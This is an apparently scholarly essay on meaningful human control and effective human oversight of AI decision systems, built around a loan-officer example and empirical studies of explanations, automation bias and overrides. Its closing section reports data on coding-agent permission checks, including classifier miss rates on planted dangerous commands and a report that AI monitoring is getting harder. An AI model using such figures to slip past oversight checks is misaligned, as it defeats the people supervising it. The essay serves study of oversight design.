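The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the bank's vendor knows that the training data contained hardly any self-employed applicants, but assumes that loan officers will correct for this. The officers know that they answer for each decision, but they overestimate the system and believe that it works equally well for everyone. The vendor meets only (a) and the officers only (b). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers and military commanders in this position, and call the result a *responsibility gap*, in which a system causes harm and nobody meets the conditions for being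 responsible for it. One might argue that the officers could have found out about the training data, though that depends on whether anyone would have told them.

Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes two worries that people often confuse. One is that nobody may be responsible, and the other is that somebody is responsible but we can't find out who, perhaps because hundreds of people worked on the system. Baum and colleagues prefer to speak of a *control gap*, which people close by building systems with a morally acceptable level of risk rather than by finding someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly want tracing to guarantee that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm. Naming someone in an organisation chart would not achieve this if that person has had no training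 on the system.

### Whose reasons count?

People who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which reasons are relevant, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2020) made the choice of reasons more systematic by ordering them by their distance from the system's behaviour. A driver may want the car to steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, or to sleep well and do a good job the next day. *Proximal* reasons are simpler and closer in time to the action, while *distal* reasons are more remote and general, and include plans, values and social norms. A car can brake, merge and give way correctly and still fail to track the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

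They suggest that the system should respond to the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, a driver called Lucy asks to steer manually and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstacle, the car takes back control, because her wish to steer now conflicts with the more distal reason of safety. In the loan office, this rule would put a law against discrimination above an officer's hunch about an applicant. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that reasonable people may disagree about which distal reasons a system should track. A bank can use their scale to write down its choice, but it still has to make that choice itself. If the bank doesn't write the choice down before the test, it can later pick whichever reasons its system happens to track.

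Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern *normative reasons*, which are facts that really count in favour of an action, rather than *motivating reasons*, which are the considerations a person actually acts on. A loan officer who refuses a loan because they wrongly believe the applicant has lost a job has a motivating reason but no corresponding normative one. Veluwenkamp bases the argument on the theories of responsibility behind tracking, which concern normative reasons. Drug addicts act on motives, a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

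This is hard to reconcile with the case of the commander who launches the unlawful attack. The weapon carries out the commander's motives and ignores strong normative reasons, yet is meant to satisfy the tracking condition. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) raises a similar difficulty with a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, intending to gamble away their child's college fund. A car that tracked only normative reasons might refuse, and many people would find that unacceptable.

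One way to reconcile the two positions is to apply the normative standard to what the whole process is capable of. The commander could have recognised the law as a reason and called off the attack, whereas an addict with an overpowering craving could not have stopped. The commander and the weapon together could therefore have responded to good reasons, and the commander misused that capacity. Similarly, the loan officer who refuses people out of dislike for their postcode deserves blame because the officer could have responded to better reasons.

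Veluwenkamp's other argument concerns responsibility. A reason is *agent-neutral* if it applies to anyone in the circumstances, as the prevention of suffering may do. It is *agent-relative* if it depends on who has it, as when I have a reason to visit someone because she is my mother. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. The argument then runs:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
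2. Tracking is important for this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are the ones in control.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the operator's reasons are also the designer's, so tracking cannot tell us which of them is responsible.

The account, as its supporters first defended it, is therefore incompatible with classical utilitarianism and many related theories, which would be an odd result for a set of design requirements. Veluwenkamp considers three responses. Supporters could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would rule out widely held moral theories. They could define tracking in terms of motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, which he finds the most plausible.

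Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come with a person's role. A research leader must protect unpublished manuscripts as a member of a particular institution, even if the duty ultimately rests on reasons that anyone has. They accept that this restricts the account to cases where somebody holds such a role. Roles do narrow the search in a bank, where the officer has a duty to read the file and the vendor's programmers do not. But two officers who work on the same file have the same duty, so their roles do not distinguish them. Veluwenkamp's third option avoids that problem and requires little change, since the tracing condition already describes what a responsible person must understand. It also answers his objection by separating the two conditions more clearly, so that tracking concerns whether the process responds to the right reasons and tracing concerns who is responsible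 for it.

### When the reasons do not settle the answer

The formula for tracking assumes that the reasons support exactly one decision on every file, which Kozlovski denies. He uses the term *reasons underdetermination* for choices in which the reasons neither make one option better nor make the options equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Often neither is better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and for most people it wouldn't.

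Kozlovski mentions business loan approval as a high-stakes case where this matters. Suppose a bank can fund only one of two firms, a bakery with twelve employees and thin margins or a software company with high margins and no collateral, and an AI system scores them 0.61 and 0.58. If the bank cares about local jobs as well as repayment, there may be no common unit for weighing the two, and the difference of 0.03 may reflect only how somebody set the weights. In Kozlovski's view, the proximity scale doesn't help, because using it also requires measuring reasons against one another.

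The problem also affects tracing. Kozlovski imagines an AI meal planner that picks a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess". Creaminess is a reason to choose the banana, but sweetness is a reason to choose the pear, and the planner cannot explain why one outweighs the other. An officer with an explanation like this could confirm that the system didn't refuse the bakery on clearly bad grounds, which may be enough to hold the officer accountable, but could not tell the baker why the other firm got the money. Kozlovski also worries that people who see good reasons on both sides will stop contesting what the system recommends.

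He describes several possible responses. The designers could pick one precise version of a vague standard, which gives consistent answers but is partly arbitrary. The system could decline to recommend an option, which would make it much less useful if such cases are common. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that a person can create a new reason for one of the options by committing to it.

Because reasons can underdetermine a decision, tracking cannot require a single correct one, but it can require something weaker. Let *A*(*c*, *p*) be the set of decisions that the reasons permit. The process tracks those reasons if *D*(*c*, *p*) always belongs to the set and changes when the set no longer contains it. For most files the set has one member. For the bakery and the software company it has two, and somebody has to choose. If Chang is right, an officer who commits the bank to supporting local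 employers adds something that no better reading of the files could have supplied. But another officer might reasonably choose differently, and applicants may object if the decision depends on which officer got the file. The bank could avoid this by making the commitment once, as a policy, and letting applicants challenge it.

### Compliance, dignity and responsibility

Eggert (2024), in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, doubts that meaningful human control does much to solve the moral problems people invoke it for. She discusses three: autonomous weapons may violate the laws of war, offend human dignity by leaving life-and-death decisions to algorithms, and make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Wilson and colleagues find all three problems in civilian AI too, including AI in finance.

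Eggert points out that the laws of war permit many killings that are morally wrong, such as the "collateral" killing of civilians in pursuit of an unjust aim. A human who makes a weapon comply with the law may therefore still oversee wrongful killing. Similarly, an officer may make sure that every refusal follows a bank policy that is itself unfair. This is a good reason to ask which principles a system should comply with, but it doesn't refute Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who never claimed that control guarantees good conduct.

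She also sees a tension between control and autonomy. If human control means direct control in real time, a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself cannot be under human control, and arguments for meaningful human control amount to arguments for a ban. This conclusion follows from that definition of control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject. Wood likewise argues that limits on a weapon's operation and targets, set before launch, can preserve control and clear responsibility even when nobody watches it choose a target. Eggert had already objected that human control before activation doesn't show that none is necessary afterwards.

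Who is right depends largely on how well people can foresee the conditions of use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves doubt that current procedures ensure a general knows enough before deploying such a weapon. They cite a list of what the general would have to know, including whether the weapon can obey the law in that particular battlespace and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A lender has an easier task, since it can test its system on old files, pause it and reopen refusals. But its limits may also fail when conditions change, for instance if a large local employer closes and hundreds of reliable borrowers look like bad risks.

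Eggert thinks control can provide a basis for responsibility, but mainly by treating the harm as an omission, because a person could have intervened and did not. On that view, the loan officer is responsible for a wrongful refusal because they failed to override it. Tracing also covers earlier actions. Like the drunk driver, the manager who bought the system, knew its weaknesses and set the pace of work can be responsible for what they did months earlier, even if no officer could have caught the error on the day.

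The account leaves the dignity problem largely unanswered. Eggert notes that humans may be able to grasp the gravity of taking a life in a way that machines cannot, but she doubts that human control ensures respect for dignity, given how cruelly people behave in war. A loan officer can also treat an applicant with contempt. More importantly, a bank could meet the tracking and tracing conditions without any loan officers, if its system responded to the right reasons and a manager understood it and accepted responsibility for it. No person would then have considered an applicant's case, even if the applicant wanted that.

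## Understanding: what the human needs to know

A loan officer who can overrule a default warning still needs some basis for deciding when to do so. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call this *epistemic access* and define it as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". Overseers need only enough knowledge to recognise a risk and identify which action would reduce it. For the officer, this means understanding the applicant's case, the system's output and the officer's own role. An officer can understand one of these well and know little about the others.

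### The case, the output and the role

To understand the *case*, the officer needs information that doesn't come through the system. Suppose an applicant earns 48,000 euros a year and a clerk types in 4,800. The system flags the application, which is reasonable given that income. An officer who sees only the system's summary will see a very low income and a warning, and agree. That agreement adds no evidence to the flag, because both depend on the same typing error. The payslip would have exposed the mistake.

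Understanding the *output* means knowing what the score measures, how often it is wrong and for whom. Suppose the system predicts whether a loan applicant will miss three payments in the first year. A loan officer who mistakes this for a prediction that the applicant will never repay may refuse seasonal workers who fall behind every winter but always catch up.

A single error rate can mislead too. Suppose 150 of the 200 flagged applicants are salaried and 50 are self-employed, and that 90 of the salaried and 10 of the self-employed would miss those payments. Half of the flags are then right. An officer who knows only this figure will trust the flag too little for salaried applicants, where it is right 60% of the time, and far too much for the self-employed, where it is right 20% of the time.

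The officer also needs to understand their *role*, including what happens after they decide. An officer who believes a colleague reviews all refusals may sign doubtful ones and leave the checking to the colleague. If the colleague assumes the officer has read the file, nobody reads it. The officer should also know whether an applicant can appeal, how long a correction takes, and whether the bank retrains the system on officers' decisions. If it does, an officer who accepts bad flags helps produce more of them.

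Reviewers notice when they lack this knowledge. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which experts in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Participants often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. One of their main requests was a clear account of their role and responsibilities. They preferred approaches that used the AI's strengths and weaknesses, for instance to find points it had awarded unjustly.

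### How a model works and when to doubt it

An officer could learn exactly how the model turns an applicant's details into a score and still not know which scores to distrust. A colleague who knows only that the model often goes wrong on self-employed applicants is better prepared to review its scores. A reviewer has to decide whether to follow a particular output, and a description that applies equally to the model's right and wrong outputs doesn't help with that.

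Knowing how the model works does help when it reveals a fault in the case at hand. If an explanation shows that a flag rests mainly on past unemployment, and the officer has the applicant's new employment contract, the officer has good reason to doubt the flag. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier research in which people made better decisions about relying on an AI system when explanations showed where and why it might fail than when explanations described its reasoning in general.

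A record of past errors can't reveal a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. Someone who knows that the model relies heavily on the length of a credit history could predict trouble before the bank starts lending to recent immigrants. But this person could be a developer or a risk manager who then warns the officers, since the officers need the warning more than the theory behind it.

People might also learn from experience when to doubt a system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this kind of learning. Loan officers are badly placed to learn this way, though, because a default may come years after the decision, and the bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

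### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

A useful explanation would lead people to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this because it also rises when people follow a mostly reliable system's advice more often, whether that advice is right or wrong.

Even by that generous measure, explanations add little. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies. People who received AI predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without help, but only 0.09 better than people who received the predictions alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). The gain over predictions alone was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which was not statistically significant, and 0.28 in those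 with the highest risk. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) distinguished between right and wrong AI advice. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. An AI system gave advice that was right for 75% of the cars. Half of the participants also read an explanation. Independently of this, half saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photos and on the technical details.

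| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 74.7% | 64.2% |

Explanations significantly increased agreement with right advice and made no clear difference to agreement with wrong advice. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, mostly because people agreed more often with a system that was usually right. The separate verdicts significantly increased agreement with wrong advice as well. This happened when the two verdicts matched, which participants apparently took as confirmation. A match didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time either way.

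*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) found similar results in lending. Its 288 participants, most with little experience of lending, each decided eight loan applications. Explanations that showed how much each detail of an application had counted toward the AI's answer did not significantly improve accuracy. In exploratory analyses, participants did better with *counterfactual* explanations, which state what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, although they found these harder to understand.

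The same explanation may also affect people differently. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combined part of the loan data with data from a hiring experiment and examined cases where the AI was wrong and expressed low confidence. Explaining the individual prediction, rather than giving general rules about the model, reduced copying among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among people who do. This result rests on only 133 decisions and was barely significant (p = 0.041).

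Across five earlier studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, while clickable sources did more to discourage people from accepting wrong ones. A source gives the reader something to check. A loan officer can check "income too low for this loan" against a payslip in seconds, but has little way to check "spending pattern similar to past defaulters".

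How useful people find an explanation is a poor guide to whether it works. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated having explanations as more useful than having none, yet they reported using them in 48.1% of cases where the AI was wrong, not much less often than in cases where it was right (55.5%).

### Confidence scores

A confidence score shows more directly than an explanation when to doubt the system. It is reliable only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that the system is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Calibration on average is not enough for a loan officer, because the score could be too low for salaried applicants and too high for the self-employed, and still look accurate across all 1,000 applications.

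People respond strongly to an AI's confidence scores. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, high AI confidence more than tripled the odds that participants would follow the AI, and it made the task feel easier. The eight applications were balanced so that high-confidence predictions were wrong as often as low-confidence ones. Participants were still more accurate when the AI's confidence was high, perhaps because those applications were easier for people too.

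A low confidence score can make people more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate. In a breast cancer study, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low AI confidence reduced users' trust in the system and their agreement with it, and users took longer over their diagnoses. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not by themselves improve joint decisions. This is likely because someone who doubts the system's answer still needs another way to find the right one. For example, an officer who sees "55% confident" and has no payslip, contract or phone number for the applicant can only guess.

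### Judging first

Some designs require people to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's output. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts the habit of accepting advice automatically. For example, a loan officer would record "grant" or "refuse" before seeing whether the system had flagged the application.

People often abandon their first judgment, even for bad advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. Those without AI experience who read a text explanation switched to a wrong suggestion in 73.3% of cases. When participants without AI experience had chosen wrongly and the AI was right, they switched only 51.0% of the time. These figures suggest that making a judgment first does little to protect people from bad advice, though the researchers did not test them statistically.

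AI advice influences experts too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' independent estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue with the estimates they made with AI advice. In their final estimates, the experts gave their own assessments only slightly more weight than the advice, and the advice seemed to influence them more under time pressure. Averaging two estimates can be sensible if both are about equally reliable, but the experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether this improved their own or made it worse.

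Older experiments with one-off decisions were more encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three forcing measures failed to reduce bias in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

Judging first can also preserve a person's uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which some of the 853 participants saw AI advice automatically. When nothing was at stake, the advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers by 33 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 20. With something at stake, accuracy still fell by about 13 points. The experiment compared advice with no advice, so it doesn't prove that judging first would have prevented these effects. But an officer who writes "unsure" before seeing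 the flag has at least identified a file that needs another look. An officer who learned the job from the system's flags, though, may only reproduce them, even when judging first.

### When the system is better than the reviewer

Sterz and colleagues point out an irony in human oversight. Organisations often introduce AI systems because they expect them to outperform people, and then ask the same people to oversee them. Suppose the system is right about 95% of loan applications, the officer alone would be right about 80%, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the probability that the system is right is

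(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.83.

An officer who overruled the system every time they disagreed would be wrong about five times out of six. If the officer is relying only on a general impression of the file, Himmelreich's advice to commit to deferring to the system makes sense.

Experiments show a similar problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Mishra's participants judged 62% to 67% of the cars correctly, depending on what they saw, but would have reached 75% by always following the advice.

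A specific fact can still justify overruling a much better system. The officer with the payslip knows that the score rests on a false income, and doesn't have to be good at predicting defaults to see that this matters. So a reviewer who can't check the whole output should check the parts that are within reach:

- whether the details the system used are correct and up to date
- whether the bank has tested the system on applicants like this one
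- whether the answer breaks a rule, such as a limit on repayments relative to income

The officer cannot tell from any of this whether the model has correctly weighed a hundred details of the applicant's spending. The best evidence is how the system did on similar applications whose outcomes the bank already knows. People can also check an AI system by monitoring its actions and the reasoning it writes out, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

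A partial check can also create false confidence. An officer who finds that the income, address and arithmetic are correct may feel they have verified the prediction too. Mishra's participants made a similar mistake when they took matching verdicts as confirmation. Recording "details checked, prediction not assessed" would be more accurate than recording "approved".

Sterz and colleagues describe *conformal prediction*, a technique that can direct people to the doubtful cases. The system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, that answer goes through automatically. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, decisions were more accurate when people could choose only from such a set. The loan officer would get the applications for which the set contained both "grant" and "refuse". But the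 chosen probability usually holds only on average, so the system could still issue too many wrong answers about self-employed applicants with no human review.

### The minimum for agreement to mean something

An officer's agreement is evidence that a flag is right only if the officer would have been less likely to agree with a wrong one. Let *a* be the share of the system's advice that is right, *r* the share of right advice that the reviewer follows, and *w* the share of wrong advice that the reviewer follows. Then

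P(advice is right | reviewer agrees) = *ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*).

If *r* and *w* are equal, as they are for the officer who follows every flag, the result is *a*, and the agreement is no evidence that the advice was right. Mishra's participants did only slightly better. With explanations, *a* was 0.75, *r* was 0.746 and *w* was 0.623, so their agreement raised the probability that the advice was right from 75% to 78%. Without explanations, the result was also about 78%.

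To do better, the officer must know something that helps tell right flags from wrong ones. The error rates could be enough, since an officer who accepts flags on salaried applicants and questions those on the self-employed will follow wrong advice less often. But the bank could program that rule into the system. To add something of their own, the officer must also look at evidence about the applicant that the system lacks or may have got wrong. To judge whether a new fact matters, they must know what the flag predicts. A new permanent job makes missed payments in the first year less likely, but an inheritance expected in ten years does not.

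Knowing their role helps the officer judge how sure to be. If the bank can reopen a refusal within days, the officer might refuse despite a slight doubt. If the applicant would lose a house because of the refusal, the same doubt is a good reason to phone them first.

The officer can do all of this without knowing how the model calculates its score. A manager could test whether an officer knows enough by asking, before the officer signs, what evidence would have led them to the opposite answer. If the officer can't think of any, they are only repeating the model's flag.

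## Intervening: the power to change the result, and whether people use it

An officer who notices that a refusal rests on a typing error helps the applicant only if they can change the answer and do so. Sterz and colleagues therefore treat epistemic access, which covers noticing such errors, as only one of four conditions for effective human oversight. By "effective" they mean that the person reduces the risks a system creates.

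### The four conditions

*Causal power* means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. An officer who lacks only causal power sees the error and presses "grant", knowing that the bank's software will change the decision back to a refusal overnight. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a *pseudo-option*. An option can be unattractive and still be real, as when a worker could halt a whole production line but has no good reason to.

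An officer lacks only *epistemic access* when they have authority, attention and good will, but the summary on their screen already misstates the applicant's income.

*Self-control* means that the person can choose any course of action open to them and follow through. For example, an officer at the end of a double shift might see that a flag is wrong and mean to grant the loan, but press "confirm" out of habit, as they did for the previous eighty files. The job itself may be at fault, since Sterz and colleagues also say that a person lacks self-control if their work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

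*Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role. A loan officer whose bonus depends on a low default rate may refuse a flagged applicant who they know will probably repay, because refusing avoids any risk of default.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what they do in the role. The officer with the bonus is therefore fully responsible for the refusal, but is not an effective overseer. The officer also makes a meaningful contribution under the working definition, which doesn't require a contribution to be good. Effective oversight requires more than a meaningful contribution. How much more depends on the job, because all four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each is enough in a given setting.

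### What it costs to disagree

Even when an officer has the authority to overrule the system, doing so can take a lot of time. Suppose the bank allows 25 hours for 1,000 files, or 90 seconds each, and requires a ten-minute report for every override. The careful officer makes 60 overrides and spends ten hours writing reports, which leaves 15 hours for reading, or 54 seconds per file. The officer who always follows the system writes no reports and keeps the full 90 seconds per file, but doesn't need that time.

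Requiring a supervisor's approval only when an officer disagrees with the AI has a similar effect. It may prevent some bad overrides, but it also makes agreement the easier choice when the officer is unsure.

The options on the screen also matter. An officer who suspects that an income figure is wrong needs a way to hold the file and ask for a payslip. If the only choices are "grant" and "refuse", the officer has to guess, and a guess is hard to defend against a system that is usually right. Sterz and colleagues also suggest letting overseers slow a system's output, which would help an officer when files arrive faster than anyone can read them.

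People who have to answer for their decisions may be more attentive. But Sterz and colleagues point out that they may also let a wrong output stand if overriding it means filing a report and they doubt they could justify themselves. A bank could reduce this imbalance by also asking staff for reasons in a random sample of cases where they accept the output.

Some of the imbalance would remain even without reports. If an officer grants a flagged loan and the borrower defaults, the bank can see who ignored the warning, but nobody finds out if the officer refuses a reliable applicant. An officer who worries about their record therefore has a reason to follow the flag even when they think it is wrong.

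### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation tends to make the human part of the work harder. Designers automate the tasks they can, partly because they consider human operators unreliable. Operators do the rest, monitor the system, and take over when it fails. But people learn how to take over by doing the work themselves, and they lose that skill without practice. They also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

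Watching is itself difficult. Bainbridge drew on research showing that even motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Sterz and colleagues mention a related effect that psychologists call "learned carelessness," in which people stop paying attention to a reliable system, see no bad consequences for a while, and become careless about it.

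Suppose the bank lets the system decide 800 clear applications and sends the officer only the 200 doubtful ones. The officer's average file is now harder, and without seeing ordinary applications, the officer gradually loses the sense of what a normal file looks like. If the officer signs all 1,000 instead, and the system is right 95% of the time, careful reading changes nothing in 19 files out of 20.

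Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors will not have. For the same reason, a bank that tests its officers in the first year after introducing a system may get a better result than it would ten years later. Bainbridge suggested short periods of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Ironically, the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

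### Screeners who resisted a faulty score

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a *commission error*, the person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are.

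Early experiments gave little reason to expect that people would find the right balance. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked participants on the online work platform Mechanical Turk to predict how risky criminal defendants were. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. They were also 36.4% more likely to go above the score for Black defendants than for white ones, and 21.5% less likely to go below it. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) extended this work to lending, again with lay participants whose decisions did not affect real applicants or defendants.

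Experts making real decisions did better in a case that researchers could study only because of a software fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the screen also labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. For some time, the live system wrongly entered zeros for some details of a family's history. The researchers later calculated the scores it should have shown.

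Workers overrode the mandatory label and did not investigate in 34% of cases, although they needed approval to do so. When the label appeared only because of the miscalculation, they overrode it in 43% of cases. They were also good at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They were less successful at noticing scores that were too high, except in the top range.

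The outcomes of the investigations support the workers' judgment. Among investigated families in that score range, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, but for only 15% of the others.

Workers could have produced this pattern without noticing that anything was wrong. Someone who ignored the score and read the family's records would have come closer to the correct score than to the displayed one. But the workers did not ignore the tool altogether. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after its introduction, while the share they investigated among cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. They seem to have used the score and checked it against other evidence. They still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases, though some of those reports may have justified an investigation for reasons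 outside the score.

### Professionals who overrode the wrong advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a less encouraging result from a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 people act as applicants, who added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with other details, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

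In 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, from Germany and Italy, each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well.

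Participants followed the AI's advice only weakly, and they followed the fair version no more than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either version, but those who had the AI's advice earned no more than those without it.

Participants often overrode the AI, but the discriminatory advice still affected their choices. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

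Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the weak reliance as algorithm aversion, and say that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. Their data support the more limited claim that participants' stated preferences influenced their choices, but no more with the fair AI than with the discriminatory one or with no AI. The AI added its own bias but did not change how likely people were to act on theirs.

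Thirteen participants discussed their choices in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. In response, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

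### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably the information people had. The hotline workers heard the call and could look up the family's records, including details that were wrong in the score. The professionals in the experiment saw only the six characteristics of each applicant that the generic AI used. They could weigh these differently from the AI, but they couldn't check a payslip or phone anyone.

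The faults were different too. A zero for a family with a long history is a factual mistake about one case, and a worker who knows the history has an obvious reason to disagree. The generic AI's fault was that it counted gender and nationality at all. Participants could see this on the screen, so ignorance doesn't explain why they let it influence them. Their intentions may explain it better, since they earned money for picking good performers, not for treating applicants equally. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who has to both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates.

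Experience also matters, as Bainbridge would have predicted. The hotline workers had learned to judge reports before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well. Many participants in the European experiment were experienced too, but their years in banking had not taught them to predict how much a stranger would return in a game.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that much of the research on automation bias concerns cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a person could discover the correct answer at the time. Algorithm aversion appears mostly in forecasting, where even the best judge will often be wrong. Loan decisions combine the two, because an officer can verify an applicant's income but can only predict repayment. Officers are therefore probably better at catching wrong details than at improving the forecast.

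None of these explanations is certain, because the studies differ in all these respects at once. They also used different measures, and a person could do well on one and badly on another. Green and Chen measured the accuracy of predictions, De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly measured agreement with a corrected score, and Gaudeul and colleagues measured discrimination and earnings.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

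Programmers who work with AI agents may face hundreds of small approval decisions a day. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, but that figure excludes the actions that many users let it take without asking. According to Anthropic, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and most had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

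Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands also suggests that human reviewers would have added little to an automated check, because they mostly caught commands it had already caught. The automated classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the human testers caught only six of those. Using both together would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own code.

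Users can also intervene while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent instead of approving each step.

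That is plausible, but the figures compare users at different levels of experience, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone.

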